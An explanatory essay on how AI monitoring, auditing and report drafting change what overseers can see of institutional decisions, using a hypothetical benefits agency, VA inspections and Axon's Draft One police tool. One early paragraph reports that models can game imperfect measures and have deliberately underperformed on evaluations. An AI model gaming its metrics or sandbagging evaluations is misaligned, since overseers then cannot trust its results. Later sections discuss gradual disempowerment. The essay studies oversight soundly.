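# How AI monitoring and auditing change what human overseers can see of institutional decisions

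## How overseers learn what an institution decides, and where AI enters

Oversight, in government and in business, is the supervision of decisions by *overseers*, who answer for the decisions without making them. Overseers include company boards, regulators, courts, legislative committees and inspectors general, who head independent watchdog offices inside US government departments. They are rarely present when a decision is made, because a large institution makes too many decisions in too many places, and most are over before anyone outside hears of them. Overseers instead receive an account, such as a case file, a table of figures, an audit finding or a briefing. They know the *underlying process*, meaning the steps, evidence and reasons that actually led to the decision, almost entirely through such accounts.

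AI systems now produce a growing part of these accounts. Whether overseers see more or less as a result depends partly on what information the older arrangements lost, and they lost a good deal even before software was used.

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who then knows more about the work than the principal does and may also want something different from it. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that company managers will not watch over other people's money as carefully as its owners would. Tshilidzi Marwala retells this history in *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?* (United Nations University, 2026) and lists the usual remedies as contracts, incentives, audits and oversight. The problem can arise without bad faith. A caseworker with forty open files and a target for closing them will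 write short notes that leave a supervisor guessing about the work.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies this analysis to AI systems that act on someone's behalf. The paper argues that most current systems have no hidden agenda, but that a system trained on an imperfect measure can score well without serving the measure's purpose. It also cites experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. An overseer who installs an *AI monitor*, an AI system that watches, screens or audits decisions, therefore relies on a second agent to watch the first.

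### One decision on its way to an overseer

A hypothetical benefits agency, with figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy, makes 100,000 decisions a month on claims for support. Of these, 500 are seriously wrong because the agency refuses someone who qualifies or pays someone who does not. The *base rate*, meaning the share of all cases that really are problems, is 0.5 percent, or one in 200. Nobody at the agency knows how many decisions are wrong or which ones, so someone has to check decisions to find the errors.

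One of the 500 concerns a cleaner whose working hours fell in March. She claims a housing supplement, explains on the phone that her pay has dropped, and sends her latest payslip, which is from February. The caseworker sees a wage above the limit and refuses the claim.

Then the caseworker makes the record. He picks "income above limit" from a menu and attaches the payslip. The form has no field for the phone call, so the one fact that would have changed the outcome never enters the file. Real institutions leave far more than phone calls out of their records. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national hospital system for former members of the armed forces, which sometimes holds psychiatric patients against their will. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (2026), the department's inspectorate, the Office of Inspector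 General (VA OIG), found that 64 percent of facilities did not track these holds. Clinicians at those facilities may have decided every case well, but nobody above them could count the cases, let alone compare them.

Suppose the agency's quality team then re-examines a random sample of 1,000 files each month. On average, the sample will contain five of the 500 wrong decisions, and the team will not see the other 495. By chance, the sample may contain two in one month and eight in another, so the estimate for the whole caseload could move from 200 errors to 800 when nothing at the agency has changed. Even if the sample includes the cleaner's file, the reviewer will find that the refusal matches the payslip and miss the mistake, which lies outside the file.

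Complaints are another important way for overseers to learn about decisions. VA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 21,365 contacts to its hotline in six months. But people complain only if they notice that something went wrong and think it is worth a call. The cleaner, who received a letter saying that her income is too high, may do neither.

Assuming that overseers see a random sample is also generous. VA OIG inspects each medical facility roughly once every three years. Its *Healthcare Facility Inspection of the VA San Diego Healthcare System in California* (2026) describes a three-day visit in September 2025 to a system that treated more than 97,000 patients that fiscal year. The inspectors asked the facility's liaison to choose which employees they would interview, so that the interviews wouldn't disrupt patient care, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced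 bias. They also sent every employee a questionnaire, but it was voluntary, so the respondents selected themselves. These limits reflect the shortness of the visit rather than negligence.

After the check, someone writes a report, which leaves out more of the detail. At the benefits agency, 1,000 reviewed files become an error rate, which takes up one line in the board's monthly pack. The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* is the standard warning about this step. Foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing at launch in January 2003, and Boeing engineers studied the damage while it was in orbit. They concluded in their slides, optimistically, that the foam had probably done no harm. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, and the crew of seven died. The New York Times (2003) reported criticism by Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, who pointed out that the piece of foam was 640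 times as large as anything NASA had tested. A careful reader could have found that fact in the slides, but in Tufte's view the people relying on the studies received only "a filtered executive summary", in effect "a double filtering".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official inquiry, traced part of the trouble to an informal chain of command and decision-making that operated outside NASA's rules. In such an organisation, even complete minutes of the official meetings would leave out some of the decision-making.

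The overseer comes last and has limited time. VA OIG published its San Diego findings in July 2026, ten months after the visit, and sent them to many readers, including six congressional committees and subcommittees. It made four recommendations, on equipment storage, ice machines, oxygen tanks and a policy document, and the facility had dealt with three of them by the time of publication. VA OIG depends on the department's managers to act on its recommendations. Nick Diakopoulos argues more generally in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that an audit leads to accountability only if somebody with standing understands the information it produces and uses it.

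### Checking the controls instead of the work

An audit may reveal little about decisions for another reason. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread from company accounts into medicine, teaching, environmental management and many other fields. Auditors could not redo all that work, so they often examined the institution's internal controls, the procedures by which it checks itself.

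At the benefits agency, an auditor of this kind would ask whether the quality team reviews its 1,000 files every month, whether a supervisor signs the results and whether anyone follows up the errors. All three answers could be yes whether the agency made 500 wrong decisions that month or 5,000.

The San Diego inspection produced both sorts of finding. The inspectors saw dirty ice machines, which is a fact about the hospital's work. They also found that the hospital's policy on communicating test results lacked several required elements, including a procedure for monitoring compliance, and recommended that staff update it. A complete policy makes it more likely that patients hear about their results, but it does not show that any patient did.

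There is still a good case for auditing controls, because it is cheap and a sound control keeps protecting cases that no inspector opens. But in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power argues that organisations adapt by building systems and reporting structures to make themselves easy to inspect, and that their staff gradually come to treat the resulting figures as plain facts about performance. Marwala gives the example of a customer service worker who reduces response times at the expense of quality because the system measures response time.

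Power argues that audit trails can also do good, by giving weight within an organisation to values that would otherwise have none. The involuntary holds support his argument, because a hospital's managers can hardly be asked to reduce the number of holds until the hospital has somewhere to record them.

AI software that reads every file might let auditors examine an agency's work directly again, which they stopped doing because there was too much of it. Or the software might become one more control, and auditors would check only whether the agency has switched it on.

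### Four parts of visibility

"Seeing more" is too loose a phrase to settle which of these has happened. *Visibility* means what an overseer can learn about the underlying process, and it has four parts:

- *Coverage* is the share of decisions or events that anyone, or any system, examines at all.
- *Accuracy* is how closely the findings match what really happened.
- *Traceability* is the ability to follow a statement in a report back to the record on which it rests.
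- *Independent checking* is the ability of someone outside the institution to test a finding without taking the institution's word for it.

The last two are easy to confuse. VA OIG's figure for the number of patients in San Diego has a footnote citing an internal VA statistics page. According to the footnote, the public cannot open that page. An inspector with a login can therefore trace the number, while a journalist can see only where it came from.

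The four parts can move in opposite directions. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its monthly sample with an AI monitor that gives each of the 100,000 decisions a risk score between 0 and 100. Coverage rises from 1 percent to 100 percent. Traceability falls, because the human reviewers used to write a paragraph that cited the payslip, and nobody can trace a bare score of 83 back to a document. If the supplier keeps the model secret, an outside auditor can no longer repeat the review, which was once possible by pulling the same 1,000 files. The agency could truthfully tell its board that it now reviews every decision, but the board will not know whether accuracy has gone up or down until someone tests the monitor against cases with known answers.

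Marwala makes a related distinction between having the same information and understanding it the same way. A data scientist, a board member and a regulator can look at the same dashboard and come away with quite different ideas of what is happening. He proposes putting technical expertise inside oversight bodies. That would help them understand the score of 83 only if the supplier also disclosed how the monitor calculates it.

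### Three roles for AI

AI can take three roles along the chain: it can monitor decisions continuously, audit them afterwards, or write the report.

A continuous monitor works while there is still time to change the outcome. Banks, for instance, use machine-learning models to score card payments for fraud as the payments come in. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish monitoring, which is ongoing observation against a benchmark, from intervention, which is what a person does when monitoring reveals a risk. They are writing about people who watch AI systems, but the distinction also applies when AI watches people. A monitor that flags the cleaner's refusal helps her only if someone at the agency has the time and authority to reopen her case. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the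 means to do so.

An audit examines decisions that have already taken effect. The inspectorate of the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose AI assistant, to review inspection data (Graham, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, September 2026). Diakopoulos notes that audits can also run continuously, so the line between auditing and monitoring is not sharp. For the overseer, the important difference is whether a finding arrives early enough to stop a decision or only in time to correct it.

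In the third role, AI writes the account that other people will rely on, as when police officers use software to draft their reports from body-camera audio. The account may be a final report or the first record of a case. If it is the first record, every later check depends on it.

The VA's inspectorate has published more than most about how it works with these tools. For the San Diego inspection, its team ran standardised prompts, which colleagues had reviewed beforehand, over interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and physical observations. The inspectors then compared the output with the source material, edited the text and took responsibility for it. Every reference in the published version points to an original source. This protects traceability well, but it is less clear how well it protects against omission. An inspector who checks the AI's output for support will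 notice an unsupported claim, but will notice a missing remark only by also reading the transcript. The inspectorate's account of its method gives no count of the unsupported claims or omissions its inspectors found.

VA, the department under inspection, also uses Copilot Chat. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) indicates how widely the department has adopted AI, and chat assistants are among its most widespread AI tools. VA OIG examined them in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy, reports from that review that more than 15,000 VA staff were using two such assistants, Copilot Chat and VA GPT, and that drafting clinical notes was among the most common uses. The department did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the responses.

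According to TechTarget, a technology news outlet, VA OIG faulted the department for not designating the tools as "high-impact", a federal policy category that brings extra safeguards. VA OIG places its own use of Copilot Chat outside that category, saying that AI is never the principal basis for an inspection team's decisions. The two positions are compatible because a clinical note, unlike a summary of interviews, can directly affect a patient's treatment. But VA OIG's judgement about its own use depends on how much the tool influences inspectors' conclusions by drawing their attention to particular things, which is hard for outsiders to see.

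AI can therefore handle the same case several times. A VA doctor could draft a note with Copilot Chat. An inspector could later interview that doctor and use software to transcribe and summarise the recording, which VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) lists as current practice. Copilot Chat could then review the transcript alongside the note. Comparing the output with its sources would catch a mistake the tool made in that last step, but not one in the doctor's note, because the note is one of the sources.

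## Comparing what can be seen before and after AI takes over the monitoring

To judge what an AI monitor has changed, an overseer needs to know what people could see before it was introduced. Once an agency has stopped drawing its monthly sample and its reviewers have moved to other jobs, nobody can measure what they would have caught. The overseer's first task is therefore to start a written comparison while the old process is still running.

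The overseer makes the comparison separately for each type of decision, asking who used to see the decision being made, what record those people left, who could question them, and what will replace each of these. The questioning is easy to overlook because no inventory of data or software lists it. But a caseworker's memory is also evidence, and an appeal tribunal can ask him what the claimant said on the phone even if he wrote none of it down.

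### The benefits agency before and after

Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency buys two systems. An AI assistant takes claimants' calls, assembles each file and drafts the decision, and a much smaller group of officers approves the drafts. An AI monitor then scores all 100,000 monthly decisions for risk, and the quality team reads the 1,000 files with the highest scores instead of a random 1,000.

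| Decision | Who saw it before | Record they left | Who could question them | What replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant's circumstances are | The caseworker on the phone | Nothing about the call | Supervisor, appeal tribunal | The assistant, and a transcript if the agency keeps one |
| Whether to grant the claim | The same caseworker | A menu choice and a payslip | Supervisor, appeal tribunal | The assistant's draft, and an officer who has never spoken to the claimant |
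| Which files to check | The quality team | A list of file numbers drawn at random | An outside auditor, who could repeat the draw | The monitor's ranking of every file |
| Whether a checked file is sound | A reviewer | A paragraph citing the evidence | The board, an outside auditor | A score, plus a reviewer for high-scoring files only |
| How to treat unclear cases | Team leaders and caseworkers | Emails, meeting notes, office habit | Managers, inspectors | A setting chosen by the agency or its supplier |

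The agency may well be able to see more of the phone call than before. When the cleaner explained that her hours had fallen, one caseworker heard her but didn't record it in the file. The assistant can transcribe every call, so her remark would now be in writing, and an appeal officer could find it months later. The tribunal would lose the caseworker as a witness but have a better record of the call, provided that the agency keeps the transcript and somebody thinks to look at it.

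Overseers more clearly lose the ability to check how the monitor chose files. Even if the supplier lets an outside auditor use the model, the auditor needs the same version of the model and the same data to reproduce the monitor's ranking.

The row on unclear cases matters most for accountability, but an agency could easily leave it out because a setting doesn't look like a decision. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that discretion moves into the design of a system, where somebody chooses its objectives, data and trade-offs. An official who reviews the output sees the effects of those choices but not the choices themselves. At the benefits agency, someone might configure the assistant to treat a payslip as current only if it is less than 60 days old. Every office would then refuse people like the cleaner, and an approving officer asked to explain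 would truthfully reply that the payslip was over the limit. The overseer needs to know who chose that limit. Santoro develops the argument mainly through an imaginary city, so it gives good reason to look for such settings but doesn't show how often they cause harm.

### What full coverage adds

The case for the monitor rests on arithmetic that is hard to argue with. Suppose an inspector pulls 60 files at random from an office that decides several thousand claims a month, and 1 percent of the office's decisions share a fault, such as reliance on an old payslip. The chance that any one file is free of the fault is 0.99. The chance that all 60 are free of it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times:

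0.99^60 ≈ 0.55

So the inspector misses the fault about 55 percent of the time. Even finding it once may not help, since a single bad file looks like an isolated mistake. The chance that the sample contains two or more bad files, enough to suggest a pattern, is only about 12 percent. To bring the risk of missing the fault below 5 percent, the inspector would have to read about 300 files. If the fault affects only one case in a thousand, the inspector would miss it 94 percent of the time with 60 files and 74 percent of the time with 300.

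A monitor that screens every case does not have this gap. If the fault affects 1 percent of the agency's decisions, the monitor screens all 1,000 faulty decisions each month, though how many it flags depends on its error rates. It can also make comparisons that a small sample cannot support, such as between two offices' refusal rates for part-time workers.

But the overseer now sees only the files the monitor selects, so the agency has lost its only estimate of how many errors there are in total. In a random sample, every file had the same chance of being chosen, so the quality team could take five errors in 1,000 files to mean roughly 500 in the whole caseload. It can't do the same with the 1,000 highest-scoring files. Suppose the team finds 300 errors among them. That is 60 times as many as it used to find, and 300 claimants can have their cases corrected. The other 99,000 files, however,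 might contain 200 errors or 2,000, and the team's count is compatible with either.

The agency can recover the estimate by continuing to review a random sample of the files the monitor passed. The sample has to be fairly large to give a useful estimate. If reviewers read 300 such files and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate among the unflagged files is below about 1 percent, which could still mean up to about 990 bad decisions. Finding no errors in a sample of 1,000 would lower that limit to about 300. This takes as much reviewing as the agency did before it bought the monitor, so a manager looking for savings will be inclined to cut it.

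Reading more files also does nothing about facts that never entered a file. For those, overseers have traditionally relied on people.

### What leaves with the staff

Staff who take part in a process notice things they weren't asked to check. They remember odd instructions or object to them, and occasionally report them to someone outside. The best-known figures on how much this matters come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest edition of ACFE's *Report to the Nations*, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for.

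Tips first exposed 43 percent of these frauds. Internal audit exposed 15 percent, management review 13 percent, and automated monitoring of transactions or data 3 percent. Employees gave 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

These numbers do not show that people are fourteen times as good as software at catching fraud, because of how the cases were selected. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted it only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. A monitor that blocks a false invoice on the first day leaves a tiny case or none at all, so the frauds that software stops earliest are the least likely to appear in the survey. The survey also omits frauds that nobody discovered.

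Another of the survey's results is much more favourable to software. Organisations that proactively monitored and analysed their data had a median loss of $70,000 per fraud, against $150,000 for those that did not, a difference of 53 percent. There is good reason to distrust this association as a measure of what monitoring achieves. Organisations with a code of conduct also had median losses 50 percent lower than those without one, and a document that most employees read once is unlikely to halve the cost of fraud. Well-run organisations probably have both the code and the monitoring, and lose less for many reasons.

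The survey contains very little about AI in particular. Its category for automated monitoring does not separate AI from simple rules, such as an alert on any payment above a fixed amount. It also does not follow any organisation from before automation to after it, so an overseer cannot learn from it whether tips decline when staff leave. Finally, most wrong decisions at a benefits agency are honest mistakes, which managers may learn about in quite different ways.

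In 89 percent of the cases the fraudster took steps to hide the fraud, most often by creating false paper documents. An AI monitor that reads every document may be misled by these forgeries, but a colleague in the warehouse may know that the goods on the invoice never arrived. Customers provided 21 percent of the tips and vendors 11 percent, and an organisation keeps those outside sources however many jobs it automates. But employees often need a person to tell. Whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or other formal channel most often went first to their direct supervisor, whose job may also be cut when the organisation automates.

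Case studies of whistleblowers also suggest that insiders are hard to replace. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90 percent were employees of the organisation at fault, and 43 percent of the cases concerned government. The sample is small and consists of well-known people whose reports had some effect, so it cannot show how often insiders stay silent or report problems without effect. Roughly 80 percent of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. An agency that automates only its clerical work might therefore keep the kind of staff who appear most often in this sample, although managers learn much of what goes wrong from clerks.

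*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) reviews earlier research on artificial agents that can refuse an instruction, and on the danger that digitising an institution will leave no one able to disobey, including its human staff. A caseworker can leave a box on a paper form empty and explain why in the margin, but an online form may not let them continue without filling it in. The review found perhaps one earlier article that directly addressed whether AI could blow the whistle itself. An agency that now relies on AI to report wrongdoing in place of people is therefore relying on something researchers have barely begun to study.

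### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) builds a much larger argument on the same loss. It argues that states serve human interests partly because citizens vote and protest, and partly because states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. That dependence limits even unelected governments, since soldiers can refuse orders and officials can use discretion when applying harsh rules. If AI does this work, the restraint weakens even if nobody repeals a law or abolishes a parliament. The paper compares the result to rentier states, which can be less responsive to citizens because they depend on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing them.

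A legislative committee can summon an official and demand an explanation, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decision-making may become too complex for people to review meaningfully, and that a review may itself depend on more AI. They also note that governments might welcome the change because AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not take bribes, build rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience. A minister could reasonably want to prevent bribery and rival centres of power, but would also lose the officials who might object on grounds of conscience.

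The paper supports its argument with reasoning and historical comparison but does not test it. The argument holds at a particular agency only if the staff were already restraining the agency, AI replaces them instead of helping them, and nothing else takes over the restraint.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal casts doubt on how much staff restrain a process just by being part of it. To flag possible fraud, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as one sign of risk. Niu (2026) recounts in *The Chancellor Trap* that officers kept the formal authority to review individual files but in practice could not overcome the presumption of guilt that came with a high-risk label. To restrain a process, staff need to see the facts that would change the outcome, and someone has to act when they object. An agency can lose both conditions without dismissing anybody, so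 the number of people in a process is a poor guide to how well they can restrain it.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although conflict and organised resistance have repeatedly changed how societies use technology. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and conclude that they might fail to because companies that profit from replacing workers would use their money to influence politics and culture. Neither side measures how strong the opposition would be. Either way, people can only oppose a harm they know about. The cleaner has a letter saying that her income is too high, but no way to learn that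 several hundred others received the same letter for the same bad reason.

### Whoever filters the information

Niu focuses on this problem of knowledge and uses Chinese imperial history to explain how it arises. Emperors had the final say on everything but could not read everything, so they relied on intermediaries. At the Tang court, eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor read first. If they delivered news of a famine late, the emperor could decide on a military campaign without knowing about it. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each incoming document, and the emperor had only to approve it. He could write his own reply, but there were so many documents that the secretaries' draft in effect became the decision.

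Niu calls the modern equivalent the "Chancellor Trap", in which formal authority stays with the person who signs but practical power passes to whatever filters the evidence and writes the draft. At the benefits agency, the monitor's ranking filters the evidence, as the Tang messengers did, and the assistant writes the draft, as the Ming secretaries did. This can happen without anyone intending it, because busy officers will mostly approve a fluent draft in seconds rather than spend an hour rebuilding the case behind it.

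If the theory is right, capable administrations should have fewer failures on the public record, because they deal with failures before outsiders hear of them. Niu tested this in ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue compiled from press and investigative reports, recorded any incident in a given country and year. Niu measured state capacity with the United Nations Online Service Index, which scores governments on their online public services. The analysis compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a steady trend. Matching each year's incidents with the previous year's index left 80 observations.

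A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident (coefficient −1.004). The estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. A logistic model gave a result in the same direction that was significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it could use only 48 observations, from the six countries that had some years with incidents and some without. The index had no measurable relation to the number of incidents per head.

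Niu calls this a "plausibility probe" and acknowledges its main weakness, which is that a government that hides its failures and a government that has none leave the same empty record in these data. The UN also publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less independent information than their number suggests. The incident database includes private companies, and better online government services probably wouldn't keep an incident such as a self-driving car crash out of the news. More importantly, the index measures online public services in general, which an agency can provide well without using AI for monitoring.

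Niu adds two cases in which serious harm went on for a long time without public attention: the Dutch scandal and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove that they did not owe the money. Both countries scored very highly on digital government. These cases show that a digitised administration can harm people for a long time before the public notices, but not that it does so more often than a paper-based one, since we know of them only because they became public. Niu also suggests that the number of Robodebt complaints would have made a manual bureaucracy collapse much sooner, which is plausible but impossible to check.

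The theory holds only if failures continue at much the same rate while the filtering causes reports of them to fall. A better test would measure the failures directly. Researchers could re-examine random samples of decisions at agencies with more and less automation, count the errors, and compare those counts with the number of errors that reached a court, a newspaper or a legislature.

### Cheap expertise for the overseer

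*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) starts from a similar diagnosis and reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but courts, legislators and the public have difficulty following the experts' work. American law has coped since the railway age by checking procedure instead of substance. A judge who cannot assess an air-pollution model can still ask whether the agency compiled a record and answered objections. Power described the same retreat among auditors, and Caputo argues that it has made government slow without making it easier to understand. One recent revision of an air-quality standard took three years to change a single number, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble.

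AI might reverse the retreat by making agency decisions easier to understand. In Caputo's proposal, congressional staff could ask questions in ordinary language about the full record of a new regulation, such as which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how the conclusion changes under different ones. Courts could get inexpensive technical help in judging whether an agency's reasoning is sound.

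Caputo is most optimistic about AI in high-volume cases that apply fairly definite rules to individual facts, such as benefits decisions. Instead of a standard letter, AI could write the cleaner an explanation that mentions the February payslip and tells her what evidence would change the result. Centralised software is also easier to correct than a large staff. Changing the 60-day setting fixes every later case, whereas correcting one caseworker on appeal does little for the claimants whom other caseworkers see. A bad setting spreads just as fast, however. Caputo is more cautious about technical regulations, where AI can make a scientific dispute easier to follow but cannot settle it. For choices between competing values, such as privacy and security, Caputo would have AI set out the options and leave the choice to democratic institutions.

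Nobody has built this system yet, so the evidence for it is mostly what current models can do with long documents. Caputo names several conditions it would have to meet. Legislators must want to supervise agencies, but some prefer to stay ignorant and blame the agency later. Overseers must obtain the records, which agencies mostly control. The tools' answers must be balanced, but an agency that runs the tool explaining its own proposals could easily use it to stress the benefits and play down the drawbacks. When an agency uses AI to make decisions, Caputo would also require it to expand the administrative record to cover how it tested and changed the system.

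Whether this hopeful account or the Chancellor Trap applies depends on who controls the tool. A summary that the agency generates for a committee adds another filter between the committee and the cases, but the committee's own staff can check what that filter left out if they run a model over the complete files. Caputo suggests that bodies that already work for Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, could maintain such tools. Niu proposes that agencies log what their systems retrieved and then excluded from each welfare file, with a reason for every exclusion, so that reviewers could look for patterns in the omissions.

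Neither proposal can recover a fact that never entered any record, such as what the cleaner told the caseworker on the phone.

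## Deciding what to log and how long to keep it

The agency has no record of the cleaner's phone call because nobody had decided beforehand to record such calls. It can revisit that choice when an AI assistant replaces the caseworker, because software can record everything it receives and produces without adding to anyone's workload. A *log* is an automatic record, made at the time, of what a system received, did and produced, and who used it. But software keeps only what somebody has set it to keep, and anything else has usually gone by the time an overseer asks for it.

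Whoever writes the logging rules should therefore have in mind an outsider, such as an appeal officer or an auditor, who must reconstruct one decision months later without relying on anyone's memory.

### What an entry should contain

Suppose the cleaner calls the benefits agency on 7 April, after it has installed the assistant, and her latest payslip is dated 27 February. The assistant drafts a refusal and an officer approves it. An adequate log entry might look like this:

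| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Call 10:42 to 10:51; draft 10:52; officer opened it at 14:06:20 and approved it at 14:07:05 | In what order did things happen, and how long did the officer take? |
| Inputs | Call recording and transcript; payslip dated 27 February | What did the assistant have to go on? |
| Model and version | Supplier's model, version 4.2, installed 12 January | Which system wrote the draft, and could anyone run it again? |
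| Instructions | Instruction text 17, stored in full | What did the agency tell the assistant to do? |
| Settings | Payslips count as current for 60 days; head of claims policy raised this from 30 days on 2 March | Which rules did somebody fix in advance, and who fixed them? |
| Output | Full text of the draft refusal, giving "income above limit" as the reason | What did the assistant propose? |
| Human edits | None | What did the officer change? |
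| Person responsible | Officer 212, with authority to approve or reject drafts | Who answers for the decision? |
| Monitoring | Risk score of 12 from monitor version 2.1; file not selected for review | Did anyone check the decision afterwards? |

With this entry, an appeal officer could find the mistake in a few minutes. The transcript includes the cleaner's remark about her hours. The payslip was 39 days old when she called, so the assistant treated February's wage as her current income. Before 2 March, when the limit was 30 days, it would have asked her for a newer payslip. The officer would also learn which change led to the refusal and who made it. The officer could then search the log for other refusals since 2 March that relied on payslips between 30 and 60 days old, to find other claimants the change may have affected.

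Since the settings rarely change and aren't specific to any one case, the agency can keep one dated history of them and have each log entry refer to it.

Keeping only the inputs and the version number saves space, but rerunning the model later may not reproduce what it wrote, because a generative model can word the same case differently on each run and suppliers withdraw old versions. Rerunning is more useful for finding out why the assistant gave so little weight to what the cleaner said, which the log does not show. If version 4.2 is still available, the appeal officer can add a March payslip to the file and see whether the draft changes.

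The entry names an officer because a general statement that staff supervise the system proves very little. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that organisations tend to offer a chart of who reports to whom. For evidence, it looks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the point at which they must step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The times in the entry are also useful. A 45-second review of one file means little, since some refusals are easy to check, but reviewing several thousand files at that speed would need explaining.

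### Police reports without a first draft

American police forces' use of Draft One shows what happens when a log leaves out the output. The tool is made by Axon Enterprise, the largest supplier of body-worn cameras to US police. It uses a variant of ChatGPT to write a report from the audio, but not the video, recorded by an officer's camera. The officer fills in gaps that the tool has marked with brackets, corrects mistakes, signs a statement that they have reviewed the text, and can then paste it into the force's records system.

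In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation of the tool. It drew on Axon's manuals and on emails, policies and reports obtained from police agencies. EFF found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. After that, there was no record of which words were the AI's and which were the officer's, apart from the officer's memory.

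Small choices of wording can decide a case. People often say "yeah" to show that they are listening, and EFF asks whether the AI tool might turn that into agreement or even a confession. If the AI's draft isn't kept, an officer whose testimony contradicts the written report can blame the software, and nobody can disprove it. A supervisor also can't tell whether officers are correcting the drafts or simply signing them.

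Axon had chosen this design. At a recorded round-table, its product manager for generative AI said "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police forces and attorneys' offices. Another Axon executive argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors. EFF is right on this point, because a court that reads a conventional report knows whose words it contains without seeing the drafts.

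Some forces could not tell which of their reports had involved AI. Each of Axon's audit logs covered a single report or a single user, and recorded little more about Draft One than that someone had requested a draft and signed the statement. To count the AI-drafted reports, an auditor might have had to open hundreds or thousands of logs one by one. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it had no way to list them. They were easier to find in Palm Beach County, Florida, where the sheriff's office required a disclosure at the bottom of every such report. It could search for the words "Draft One", and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

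Axon had better information than its customers about which police reports were drafted with AI. When a journalist requested such reports from the police in Frederick, Colorado, an Axon representative first told the department that it would have to search user by user, as "this wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy". Axon then found that it tracked these reports internally, and exported the list. An agency that buys an AI system should ask which records the supplier keeps, as well as which ones the agency can see for itself.

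### What California required

California responded with a bill, SB 524, which the California Public Defenders Association sponsored and two police associations opposed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for legislators, illustrates the danger with a medical case. A doctor testified that an AI tool had described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in their yard. Someone who saw only the finished note could not tell whether the doctor or the software had drawn that conclusion.

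The resulting law, California's *Penal Code section 13663*, requires each police agency to have a policy that AI-assisted reports name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The disclosure can appear on each page or in the body of the report. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.

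The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". For the same period, the agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used.

The required disclosure sentence should make AI-drafted reports easy to find, as the disclosure did in Palm Beach County. The audit trail can hold much less than the sample entry for the cleaner, because it need not include the model version, instructions, settings or times. According to the California Legislature's summary, an earlier version of the bill would have made agencies keep every draft in a readily accessible form, but the final law requires them to keep only the first draft.

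The law also defines AI narrowly, as systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It seems not to cover an officer who types notes into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a report.

That same year, Utah passed a law requiring a disclaimer and a certification of accuracy. In its account of the law, EFF does not mention a duty to keep a draft.

### What an auditor can now learn from Draft One

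When California's governor signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply as it stood, and Axon changed the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a feature for retaining original drafts, planned for release in December 2025 to support new legislation. The feature is available to US police agencies well beyond California, but an administrator has to switch it on. Axon says it left the feature off by default so that the tool would not start storing drafts before an agency had updated its retention rules. That concern is reasonable, but an agency that does nothing still loses every draft.

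The guide also describes a usage report that covers all of an agency's users at once, which solves much of the counting problem. The audit trail shows who requested a draft, when they signed for it and which recordings they used. It also shows whether someone tried to draft a report on an incident type the agency had blocked, then changed the type and tried again, so an overseer can use it to review users' conduct as well as the software.

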